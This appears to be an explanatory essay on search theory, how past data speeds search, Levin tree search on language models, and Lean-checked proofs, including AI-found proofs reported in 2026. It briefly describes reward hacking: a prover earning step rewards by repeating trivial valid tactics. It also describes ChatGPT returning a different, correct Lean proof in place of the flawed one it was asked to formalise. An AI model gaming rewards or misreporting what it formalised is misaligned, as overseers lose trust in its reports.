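The existence theorem relies on a machine that can run any program. Achille and Soatto also prove the converse, that every universal solver must be a universal computer, because "output whatever machine M outputs" is one of the tasks it has to solve. They infer that training on sufficiently general tasks will force a model to learn universal computation. This goes further than the theorem, because the theorem is about a system that solves every task, and no finite set of training tasks guarantees such a system.

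*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses a Lag system, a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, appends one or two new ones to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol in the string. One such system, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, can simulate a universal Turing machine and hence any algorithm.

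An automated search found a prompt with which Llama 4, an openly available model, executed all 1,857 rules correctly. The model always produced its most likely output, so its behaviour was deterministic. Since each step depends only on the prompt and two symbols, checking every rule once covered computations of any length.

Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the exercise with untrained networks with random weights. They trained only an encoder, which translated the symbols into the network's inputs, and a decoder, which translated its outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size that depended on the architecture, these networks could also execute all the rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't give it the ability to compute.

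The result is limited because the network only has to act as a lookup table with 1,857 entries, while the growing string provides the memory. The construction is also slow, since a Lag system must work through the rest of the string before it can return to a symbol it has just passed. The slowdown therefore grows with the amount of memory in use, whereas Achille and Soatto's theorem requires a slowdown that doesn't depend on the problem. A model that writes a program and runs it on an ordinary computer comes much closer to meeting this requirement, and Achille and Soatto count models with such tools as agents.

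A fixed context length, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, is a stricter limit. A model with only a fixed context has finitely many possible states, so it can't be a universal computer. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this limit by sliding the context along a string of unlimited length, reading from the front and writing at the end. With ordinary decoding, the model ignores the beginning of a text that outgrows the context, so the guarantee covers only solutions whose working fits in the context, unless the model can store intermediate results elsewhere, such as in files.

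### Levin tree search on language models

In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) tried Levin tree search on language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each step in their tree is a "thought", such as one move in a puzzle, instead of a single token. At each expansion, they sampled three thoughts from the model, removed duplicates and used the model's probabilities to compute the ratios. Sampling can miss the best next thought, so their version of the theorem bounds the work by the lowest ratio among the finished trajectories in the sampled tree.

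The main alternative was guided depth-first search, which keeps extending the best-looking line and backs up only when that line runs out, so it can commit to a poor line too early. In one of the paper's examples, the first step to the left has a probability of 0.51, and the first step to the right, which leads to the solution, has 0.49. Depth-first search explores everything on the left before trying the right. Levin tree search soon switches to the right, because the lines on the left keep splitting and their ratios rise to about 11.8, above the solution's ratio of about 8.2.

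The tasks were planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), drawing logical conclusions from stated rules (PrOntoQA), and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. Pendurkar and Sharon set the budget high enough for depth-first search to finish on every problem.

| Task | Model | Levin tree search | Guided depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.4% | 49.0% |
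| PrOntoQA | Qwen 2, 7 billion | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of the 28 task-model combinations and tied in the other seven. Some of the differences are only a few problems. The two-step Blocksworld percentages fit a set of 45 problems, so 33.3% against 20.0% means 15 solved against 9. The PrOntoQA result is more reliable, at 352 against 245 out of 500. With smaller budgets, depth-first search was occasionally slightly ahead because it tends to reach some answer sooner.

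Pendurkar and Sharon also varied how strongly the search favours likely thoughts, using four-step Blocksworld and a 3-billion-parameter model. With a very strong preference, accuracy was 4.5% after five seconds but only about 8.5% after twenty. With moderate settings, which included the model's unaltered probabilities, accuracy rose from 3.5–3.8% to 10.5–12% over the same interval. With a very weak preference, it was only about 2.1% after twenty seconds.

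These experiments show that answers with low ratios were more often correct than those from depth-first search. They don't measure how quickly a solver reaches a verified answer, because Pendurkar and Sharon stopped each search at the first finished answer, right or wrong, and used a checker only to grade it afterwards. The experiments also don't compare the method with independent sampling and restarts, which need less memory and have the better guarantee when many wordings are acceptable.

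The 2018 experiments by Orseau and colleagues are closer to the theory. They tested Levin tree search on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and the rules determine exactly when a level is solved. The search, guided by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, solved most of the levels. It expanded many fewer nodes than a leading conventional planner and found much shorter solutions.

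## What past data is worth when answers can be checked

In the Sokoban experiments, the trained network sped up the search by giving good moves a higher probability. Achille and Soatto show that the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up a solver can gain this way equals the number of bits by which past data shortens the code for the solution.

### Bits saved and time saved

Let h be a trajectory that solves the problem, with length T(h) and probability ν(h). Its code length is ℓ(h) = −log2 ν(h), so its ratio of length to probability, the quantity that proper time minimises, is

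T(h)/ν(h) = T(h) · 2^ℓ(h).

Now the solver learns from data D, and the code length of the same trajectory changes to ℓ(h|D). The trajectory is as long as before, so T(h) cancels:

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)) = 2^I(h:D).

The exponent I(h:D) is the information the data carries about the solution, as measured by this model. Shortening the solution's code by d bits makes the search 2^d times faster. Achille and Soatto say the proof is simple algebra once proper time is defined correctly. The formula covers training, examples in the prompt and documents the model looks up, because it needs only the solution's probability before and after the model uses the data.

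The formula compares the same trajectory before and after training. If a different trajectory has the lowest ratio after training, the solver gains more than the formula gives for the old best one. For a solver that restarts and accepts any wording, the total probability of success replaces the probability of a single trajectory. If training raises the share of runs that succeed within 1,000 tokens from 1% to 8%, the data has saved three bits and the search is eight times faster.

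### A hint of ten bits

Suppose a solution is 2,000 tokens long and the model gives it a probability of 2^(−20). The search then takes 2,000 · 2^20, or about 2.1 billion, tokens. A hint in the prompt that raises the probability to 2^(−10) cuts this to about 2 million. At 1,000 tokens a second, the search time drops from 24 days to 34 minutes.

Ten bits are enough to pick one technique out of 1,024 equally likely ones. But if the model already gave the right technique a probability of 1/4, naming it saves only two bits, which makes the search four times faster. A page of advice about the wrong technique saves nothing. A plan that spells out every step saves all 20 bits, so the model only has to write the 2,000 tokens.

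### When training slows the search

I(h:D) can be negative. If fine-tuning on geometry lowers the probability of an algebra proof from 1/100 to 1/800, the saving is −3 bits and the search for that proof takes eight times as long.

Some losses of this kind are unavoidable because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to at most 1, so raising some means lowering others. Training saves bits on average only when it brings the model's probabilities closer to how often solutions occur, so it can't save any if the old model's probabilities already matched those frequencies.

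A cautious solver can limit the damage, much as Schmidhuber's OOPS does, by spending half its time on the old model.

### Programs found in five tries

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how well a pretrained language model can guide a search for programs. They gave the model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, and asked for a Python program that computes the label. They sampled up to five programs and kept the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. Enumerating every ten-character string instead would mean checking about 10^21 candidates.

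When GPT-5-Thinking could run code while reasoning, it found programs that were 100% accurate on new inputs in 10 of 13 tasks. Without tools, it did so in only one. Much of the search probably happened inside each run, so the small number of samples understates the work. Proper time would include that work in the trajectory's length.

In one task, the label of a 100-bit string depends on whether ten secret positions contain an even number of ones. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions, so identifying them takes about 44 bits of information. Pretraining can suggest the form of the rule, but the researchers chose the positions at random, so the model has to compute them from the examples. Its accuracy was 50.4% without tools, about the same as guessing, and 100% with them.

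Every method performed close to chance on a rule based on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. A short program can compute the rule, but the examples apparently gave the models no usable information about it.

### How much there is to learn

Achille and Soatto find the largest possible saving by replacing the model's code length with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. No real model reaches this ideal, but it sets an upper limit on what any solver could gain from data.

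Suppose a process q produces the past solutions and the new one, each independently of the others. Past solutions can then reveal something about the new one only by revealing something about q. Apart from small correction terms, the saving is therefore at most K(q), the length of the shortest description of q. The paper's theorem gives an equality, but the argument proves only this upper bound.

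The store in the earlier example holds 256 routines of 40 bits each, or 10,240 bits in total. A machine can't learn more from past solutions than the contents of this store and the rule for combining routines, however many solutions it studies.

Now suppose that solutions come from the universal prior, a distribution that gives a solution h a probability of about 2^(−K(h)) and so favours simple solutions. The universal prior takes only a few lines to define, so K(q) is tiny and there is almost nothing to learn from past solutions. Achille and Soatto show that the chance that n past solutions share more than k bits with a new one is at most n · c · 2^(−k), for some constant c. With a million past solutions, the chance of sharing more than 40 bits is at most about a millionth of c.

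This happens because each solution comes from its own random program, and nothing makes these programs share routines. An untrained universal solver already tries simple programs first, which is the right order for this source.

Complexity in the process behind the data only raises the limit on how much learning can help, so Achille and Soatto go too far when they conclude that learning helps most when that process is most complex. In a world with infinitely many facts that each matter once, the process is endlessly complex, but a solver learns nothing useful for later problems. The limit can also be high for a simple process. If a 100-byte program describes q, the bound still allows a speed-up of 2^800. The bound starts to matter when solutions are so long that the search remains impractical even after saving 800 bits.

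### Facts that keep coming back

Past data can save an unlimited number of bits only if its source has an unlimited supply of reusable information. Human writing may be such a source. Under Hilberg's law, a passage of n tokens and the next n tokens share an amount of information that grows like n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. A process with limited memory and a fixed number of fixed-precision parameters can't produce this pattern, because the information shared between its passages eventually stops growing.

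Wolfgang Hilberg's original 1990 conjecture made the stronger claim that the total information in a text also grows like n^β, as *L²M* (2025), a paper on language models for long texts, explains. The new information per token would then fall toward zero as the text gets longer. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) notes that researchers generally expect it to stay above zero. The theory of speed doesn't need the stronger claim, because a constant amount of new information per token cancels out when we calculate how much information two passages share.

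The Santa Fe process, a toy model by the mathematician Łukasz Dębowski, shows how Hilberg's law can arise. It starts with an infinite list of yes-or-no facts, each permanently set by a coin toss. A text is a series of statements, each giving the number of a fact and its value, such as "fact 7 is true, fact 2 is false, fact 7 is true". The probability that a statement is about fact k is proportional to k^(−1/β), so a few facts come up often and most very rarely.

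A reader of n statements meets about C · n^β different facts, for some constant C. Each value costs one bit the first time and nothing after that. The information that n training statements provide about m new ones is therefore the number of facts that appear in both:

C · (n^β + m^β − (n+m)^β).

In a solver, the facts might be lemmas or functions that many solutions use. If a solution depends on 30 such yes-or-no facts and the solver has already learned 25 of them, it has to try 32 combinations instead of about a billion. Achille and Soatto admit that the construction is "quite artificial", since real texts aren't streams of numbered facts that never change.

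*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) contrasts this process with tossing a coin whose bias is unknown. The coin has a Hilberg exponent of zero, because its bias is the only number to learn and the information about it grows more slowly than any power of n.

The same toy model, the Santa Fe process, has also been used to explain neural scaling laws, in which a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), Hutter rediscovered the process and derived such a law from it.

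### A scaling law for speed

Achille and Soatto assume that training data and solutions together follow the formula for shared information, with C set to 1. For n training tokens and a much shorter solution of T tokens, it simplifies to

log2(speed-up) ≈ T^β − β · T / n^(1−β).

The first term is the saving with unlimited data. Using β ≈ 0.8, based on measurements on compressed text, gives a saving of 251 bits for a 1,000-token solution and 1,585 bits for a 10,000-token one. Longer solutions gain more because they use more facts.

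The second term is the part of the saving lost because the training set is finite, and it is another form of the neural scaling law. In the Santa Fe process, a reader who has seen n tokens still encounters about β/n^(1−β) unknown facts per token, and each takes one bit to specify. These bits add up over a solution of T tokens, and each doubles the search time.

To keep the missing bits below a fixed number for solutions of up to L tokens, the number of training tokens n must grow like L^(1/(1−β)). With β = 0.8, Achille and Soatto's rule gives L^5, or 10^20 training tokens for solutions of 10,000 tokens. But in their worked example they use L^1.25 and conclude that such solutions need about 100,000 training tokens. They seem to have used 1/β as the exponent instead of 1/(1−β). The error remains in the 2026 journal version.

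The table applies the approximate formula to a solution of 10,000 tokens with β = 0.8.

| Training tokens | Bits saved | Bits missing | Search time compared with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 785 | 800 | 2^800 times as long |
| 10^10 | 1,505 | 80 | 2^80 times as long |
| 10^15 | 1,577 | 8 | 256 times as long |
| 10^20 | 1,584 | 0.8 | 1.7 times as long |

With 100,000 tokens the solver gets about half the possible saving in bits, but half the bits is very far from half the speed.

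Achille and Soatto call their figure a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch. Such a model also needs data to bring its weights into a useful configuration, a fact has to appear several times before the model can identify it as useful, and its tasks may depend on facts that were rare in training. They consider the figure realistic for fine-tuning, but a model ready for fine-tuning has already learned from a vast amount of text, so 100,000 tokens would be only a small part of the data behind its speed.

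The corrected figure isn't a forecast either, because it depends on a constant set to 1, a value of β measured on ordinary text, and the assumption that solutions relate to training data the way one passage of text relates to the next. Achille and Soatto also don't test the law on actual solving times.

Memory can also be the limit. Storing the facts in n tokens takes about n^β bits, so 10^20 tokens would require about 10^16 bits, more than a petabyte. A model could keep some of these facts outside its weights and look them up.

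### Full marks without learning

Suppose developers reward a solver only for correct answers, use an exact checker and don't penalize computing time. Levin search then earns the highest possible reward on every problem that has a solution, without learning anything from data. Achille and Soatto call a model in this state a *savant*.

A solver must learn when its time budget is too small for an untrained search. If that search would take 2^60 steps and the budget is 2^20, the solver must shorten the search by a factor of at least 2^40, a saving of 40 bits. With a budget of 2^40 it must save 20 bits, and with 2^60 it needn't save any. Achille and Soatto therefore predict that as developers increase model size and time budgets together, the amount of information a model learns will first rise, because a larger model can store more, and later fall, because the model can rely more on brute-force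 search. Accuracy stays perfect during the fall, so a graph of accuracy against size would not show it.

The argument for the fall is incomplete. It shows the least a solver needs to learn, but extra knowledge doesn't lower the reward, so training on the reward wouldn't necessarily remove it. The effect would also be slow. Each doubling of the budget replaces one bit of knowledge, so a budget a million times larger replaces only about 20 bits, as much as two good hints provide.

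Achille and Soatto report no experiments on this prediction. One could test it directly by training copies of one model with different token limits, then comparing the code lengths they assign to the same new, verified solutions. If the prediction is right, the copies with higher limits should assign longer codes. Singhal and colleagues' comparison with and without tools shows that computation can make up for missing knowledge, but not that a model with more computation learns less.

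The proposed remedy is to subtract λ · log2 τ from the reward, where τ is the proper time and λ sets the size of the time penalty. Since training lowers log2 τ by I(h:D), this is the same as adding λ · I(h:D), apart from a constant. With λ = 0.01, a model that lowers log2 τ by ten bits gains 0.1 in reward.

Achille and Soatto say that the training of many current reasoning models already includes similar objectives. But a penalty on answer length covers only part of proper time. Halving a solution's length saves as much time as doubling its probability, yet a length penalty rewards only the shorter solution. A reward for each sampled answer that is correct within a token limit does favour making correct answers more probable, so it somewhat favours a lower proper time even without an explicit penalty.

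### Storing more or storing less

The usual advice in theories of generalisation is to store as little information about the training data as possible. The minimum description length principle, for example, is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Achille and Soatto instead recommend that solvers with an exact checker learn as much from the data as they can.

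The case for storing less is strong when a model has to predict without a check. Singhal and colleagues state a standard bound for a program of L characters, from an alphabet of A characters, that fits m random examples perfectly. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs is at most

(L · ln A + ln(2L^2/δ)) / m.

The bound works because there are relatively few short programs, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck. For a 100-character program, an alphabet of 128 characters, 100,000 examples and δ = 10^(−10), the error rate is at most about 0.5%.

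A model that only memorises examples has no such guarantee. Singhal and colleagues trained BLOOM-75M, a small language model, on 100,000 examples of the rule with ten secret positions. It labelled all the training examples correctly but got only 50.7% of new ones right.

An exact checker makes bad memories much less harmful. If a prover has a false lemma in its memory, Lean's kernel rejects every proof that relies on it, so the only loss is time. Solving a later problem may also require a lemma that was useless for the training problems.

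Still, the information in a model's weights is useful only if it helps find future solutions, so remembering more isn't always better. A model that memorises house numbers stores more about its training data without proving theorems any faster. Useless entries in Solomonoff's store of routines even slowed the search. In the journal version of their paper, Achille and Soatto add that a solver should maximise what it learns only "within the limit of what the model can store and retrieve".

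Pretraining removes part of the conflict. Generalisation bounds depend on what a model learns from the examples at hand, not on what it knew before seeing them. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, that earlier knowledge came from pretraining. A 100-character program takes 700 bits to encode at seven bits per character, but only about 2.3 bits if a pretrained model proposes it once in five runs. The model may have stored an enormous amount of old data, but the new program has a short encoding, so it is quick to find and takes few new examples to confirm.

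The conflict remains for an agent that has to act quickly without an oracle. In Achille and Soatto's example, an animal could learn the physical laws of falling objects, which hold everywhere but take long calculations to apply, or it could memorise how fast a feather falls. The memorised rule would fail in a vacuum, but it gives the animal an answer in time to act. Whether the rule is worth storing depends on how much the animal's surroundings change.

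## Theorem proving with a proof checker

A mathematician who states a theorem in Lean has an exact checker for its proof, but most mathematicians have had to work without one. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step, and finished it in 2014.

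### How Lean checks a proof

Most programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and reject code that tries to divide text by a number. Lean also treats each statement as a type, whose values are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that its type is the statement being proved.

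Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that for every whole number n, if n is even, then n^2 is even. To conclude that 6^2 is even, a proof applies this theorem to the number 6 and to a proof h that 6 is even. The kernel substitutes 6 for n, confirms that h proves "6 is even", and gives the result the type "6^2 is even". If h proved "8 is even" instead, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof nests many such steps inside one another, but the kernel checks them all with a short list of rules.

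Hardly anyone writes proofs at this level of detail. People and models write tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n", and a large program called the elaborator expands them into a full proof. Xataka contrasts the elaborator, which users can extend, with the small kernel, which checks only the expanded proof. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a valid proof fail, but can't by itself get an invalid one accepted.

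### What has to be trusted

Someone who relies on a checked proof still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Running several versions on the same proof should expose such a bug, but it wouldn't expose a flaw in the logic, since every version implements the same rules.

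Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. An author can add more axioms, including the theorem to be proved, which then has a one-line proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof uses.

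Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why that list matters. The security company found a text operation for which Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results. Under the logical definition, extracting one character from an extremely distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof can use the compiled result if it adds an axiom that the compiler is correct. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's. The kernel had made no mistake, and the list included the extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

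The statement can go wrong in less visible ways. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The equation x − 5 = 0 therefore has six solutions among the natural numbers, 0 through 5. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that it has more than one solution, though few people who wrote "x − 5 = 0" would have meant that.

One safeguard is to keep the statement in a separate file that the prover didn't write. On the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) relayed Elliot Glazer's request for such a file for each open problem in two collections. Anyone could then check whether a claimed proof changed the statement or assumed extra axioms. Rute suspected this would mostly help deal with cranks, but eleven months later the community used a separate statement file for the Riemann Hypothesis.

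### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a theorem prover built by Google DeepMind, learned largely from proofs that it found itself and that Lean accepted. It is best known for its work at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Lean's website, the account in *Nature* was published in November 2025.

AlphaProof's developers needed far more formal problems than people had written, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Many were translated in several versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement, which AlphaProof could try to prove or refute. Practice on these statements could be less relevant, but the kernel still checked the proofs correctly.

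AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain. A neural network takes these goals as input, proposes further tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search uses both outputs to choose which partial proof to extend, and Lean either carries out the chosen tactic or rejects it. Levin tree search, by contrast, does not estimate how many steps remain.

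Some tactics split a goal into several. For example, a proof by induction needs both a starting case and a step from each number to the next. Because every one of these goals must be proved, AlphaProof values such a position by its hardest remaining goal.

When the search finds a proof or refutation that Lean accepts, the training algorithm makes the network more likely to propose the tactics used in it and adjusts the network's estimates of the remaining steps. The improved network can then solve harder problems, whose proofs become further training data. Solomonoff had proposed much the same cycle for his problem-solving machine.

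If AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it generates many variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations, and repeats the training on those. This is a sensible use of computing time in terms of code length, because the same trick often solves both a variant and the original. A variant's proof is therefore likely to save more bits on the original than the proof of a problem picked at random from the 80 million. But the system may spend days on a single theorem.

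At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Other models have since reached gold level with proofs in ordinary language, which need human or trained graders instead of a kernel.

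### Rewards for single steps

A single reward for the whole proof gives a model little to learn from, because an attempt that fails at the last of 100 tactics gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. But Lean processes tactics in order and reports where an error occurs, so developers can also base rewards on individual tactics, crediting the 99 valid ones and penalizing the one that failed.

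However, a valid step can be useless. Suppose each accepted tactic earns 0.01 and a complete proof earns 1. A model that proves 1 + 1 = 2 two hundred times during a failed attempt earns 2, more than it would for a short, complete proof. A valid step can also leave the prover with a goal that can't be proved. To prove that 6 is even, a prover may try to show that 6 is divisible by 4. Lean accepts this step because every number divisible by 4 is even, but the new goal is false because 6 is not divisible by 4.

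So even an exact checker can allow reward hacking if developers use its results to measure something else. Lean correctly accepts a valid step, but rewarding every valid step as progress is a mistake because the step may not bring the proof closer to completion. A safer scheme gives no reward for the number of accepted tactics and uses the first error only to decide which part of a failed attempt to discourage. The kernel must still check the finished proof, because it is the part of Lean that users have to trust, while the step-by-step responses come from the elaborator.

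A proved lemma that the main proof needs is a better sign of progress than an accepted tactic. Confirming one uncertain stage before starting the next can greatly reduce the proper time, and Lean can check each lemma as it is proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500. Once the kernel had accepted a theorem, agents could build on it without rereading its proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself.

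### The Riemann Hypothesis

Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so mathematicians had good reason to believe it before the agents began. Nobody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

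On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, but he did not publish a conventional paper. Mint reports that he published a four-page note with the Lean code and admitted he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

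| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It is easier than the real hypothesis | The statement comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The author has changed the meaning of a term | Two tools matched the theorem to a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
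| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in Lean | Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Alpöge didn't write the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line in Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then s has real part 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. The statement excludes 1 so that the hypothesis doesn't depend on that value.

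Reading the final line of Alpöge's code wouldn't have been enough, because a familiar name could have been redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines. The comparison tools were meant to rule this out. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a detailed log of his checks, also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test might well expose a faulty definition.

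A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could in principle interfere with its own verification. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an exported file that contains the raw proof but no executable code. HeadTopics reports that nanoda, an independent checker, took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, a little over three. By comparison, finding the proof took about six weeks, counting from 6 October, when Alpöge began serious work on the problem.

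Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. For anyone who trusts set theory, as nearly all mathematicians do, this answers the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

The checks weren't all complete when the news spread. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland was still running Lean's official kernel on the full export on 22 November. The joint statement lists that kernel among the checkers already used, presumably in someone else's run. The delay hardly weakens the case, because other checkers had accepted the whole export by then. The result could be false only if all of them had accepted an invalid proof, or if there was an error in a short statement that experts had read closely.

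Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The article also reports that the proof covers a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every broader class of functions.

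Mathematicians also have to work out why the proof works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation, and ASCII.jp reports that Alpöge intends to rewrite the argument more readably. Even when people do the formal work, they can check a proof before they understand it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified a proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

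### Proving the intended statement

The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because everyone agreed on what a proof would have to establish. Two other announcements in the autumn of 2026 led to arguments over this point.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether, under the equations for the flow of liquids and gases, a smooth flow always stays smooth. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that OpenAI's proof constructs a flow that breaks down in finite time under a smooth external force. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took some 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma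 revolução na matemática*) that the code is hundreds of thousands of lines long, and that it passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which we can use to estimate roughly how much of the work was blind search. That is enough for 1.3 million independent attempts at a text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of the 166-page paper. That many attempts can make up for only about 20 bits of missing knowledge, so almost everything else must have come from the model's own probabilities. The real figure could be quite different because the agents built on one another's work.

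The Clay Institute's wording allows an external force, so the theorem fits the official problem. But IT之家, citing *Scientific American*, notes that the theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force, a question that attracts more interest. There is also a dispute over whether unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University influenced the result, which OpenAI denies. That dispute is about credit, not whether the proof is correct.

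The argument over Yang–Mills theory is sharper. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the Millennium problem is to show that it exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence, but the mass gap remains open. Mint reports that on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean but withheld a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

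In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. Mathematicians can approximate the theory by a series of simpler ones and use a compactness argument to show that some of these approach a limit. This proves that a limit exists but may reveal little about it. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem, which Woit quotes, excludes such "weak-existence" unless a proof also establishes suitable properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them.

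If Woit has described the theorem correctly, it doesn't solve the existence half of the prize problem. That would make OpenAI's description misleading, but the theorem could still be valuable. Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Running the kernel again or using more checkers can't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether the committee accepted the right statement. To settle that for Yang–Mills, someone has to compare the formal definitions with a long description written for people, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis could be checked against one line in a public library.

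### When the code and the paper differ

Even when the final statement is right, the formal proof can differ from the published one. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as a paper and Lean code, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two don't correspond. They object that Lean checked a different argument, so the check is no evidence for the paper's proof. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

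They illustrate the problem with a small example, a proof that p(x) = x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)^2 and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)^2(x + 1). Lean accepted the code even though the original proof was wrong.

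One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result.

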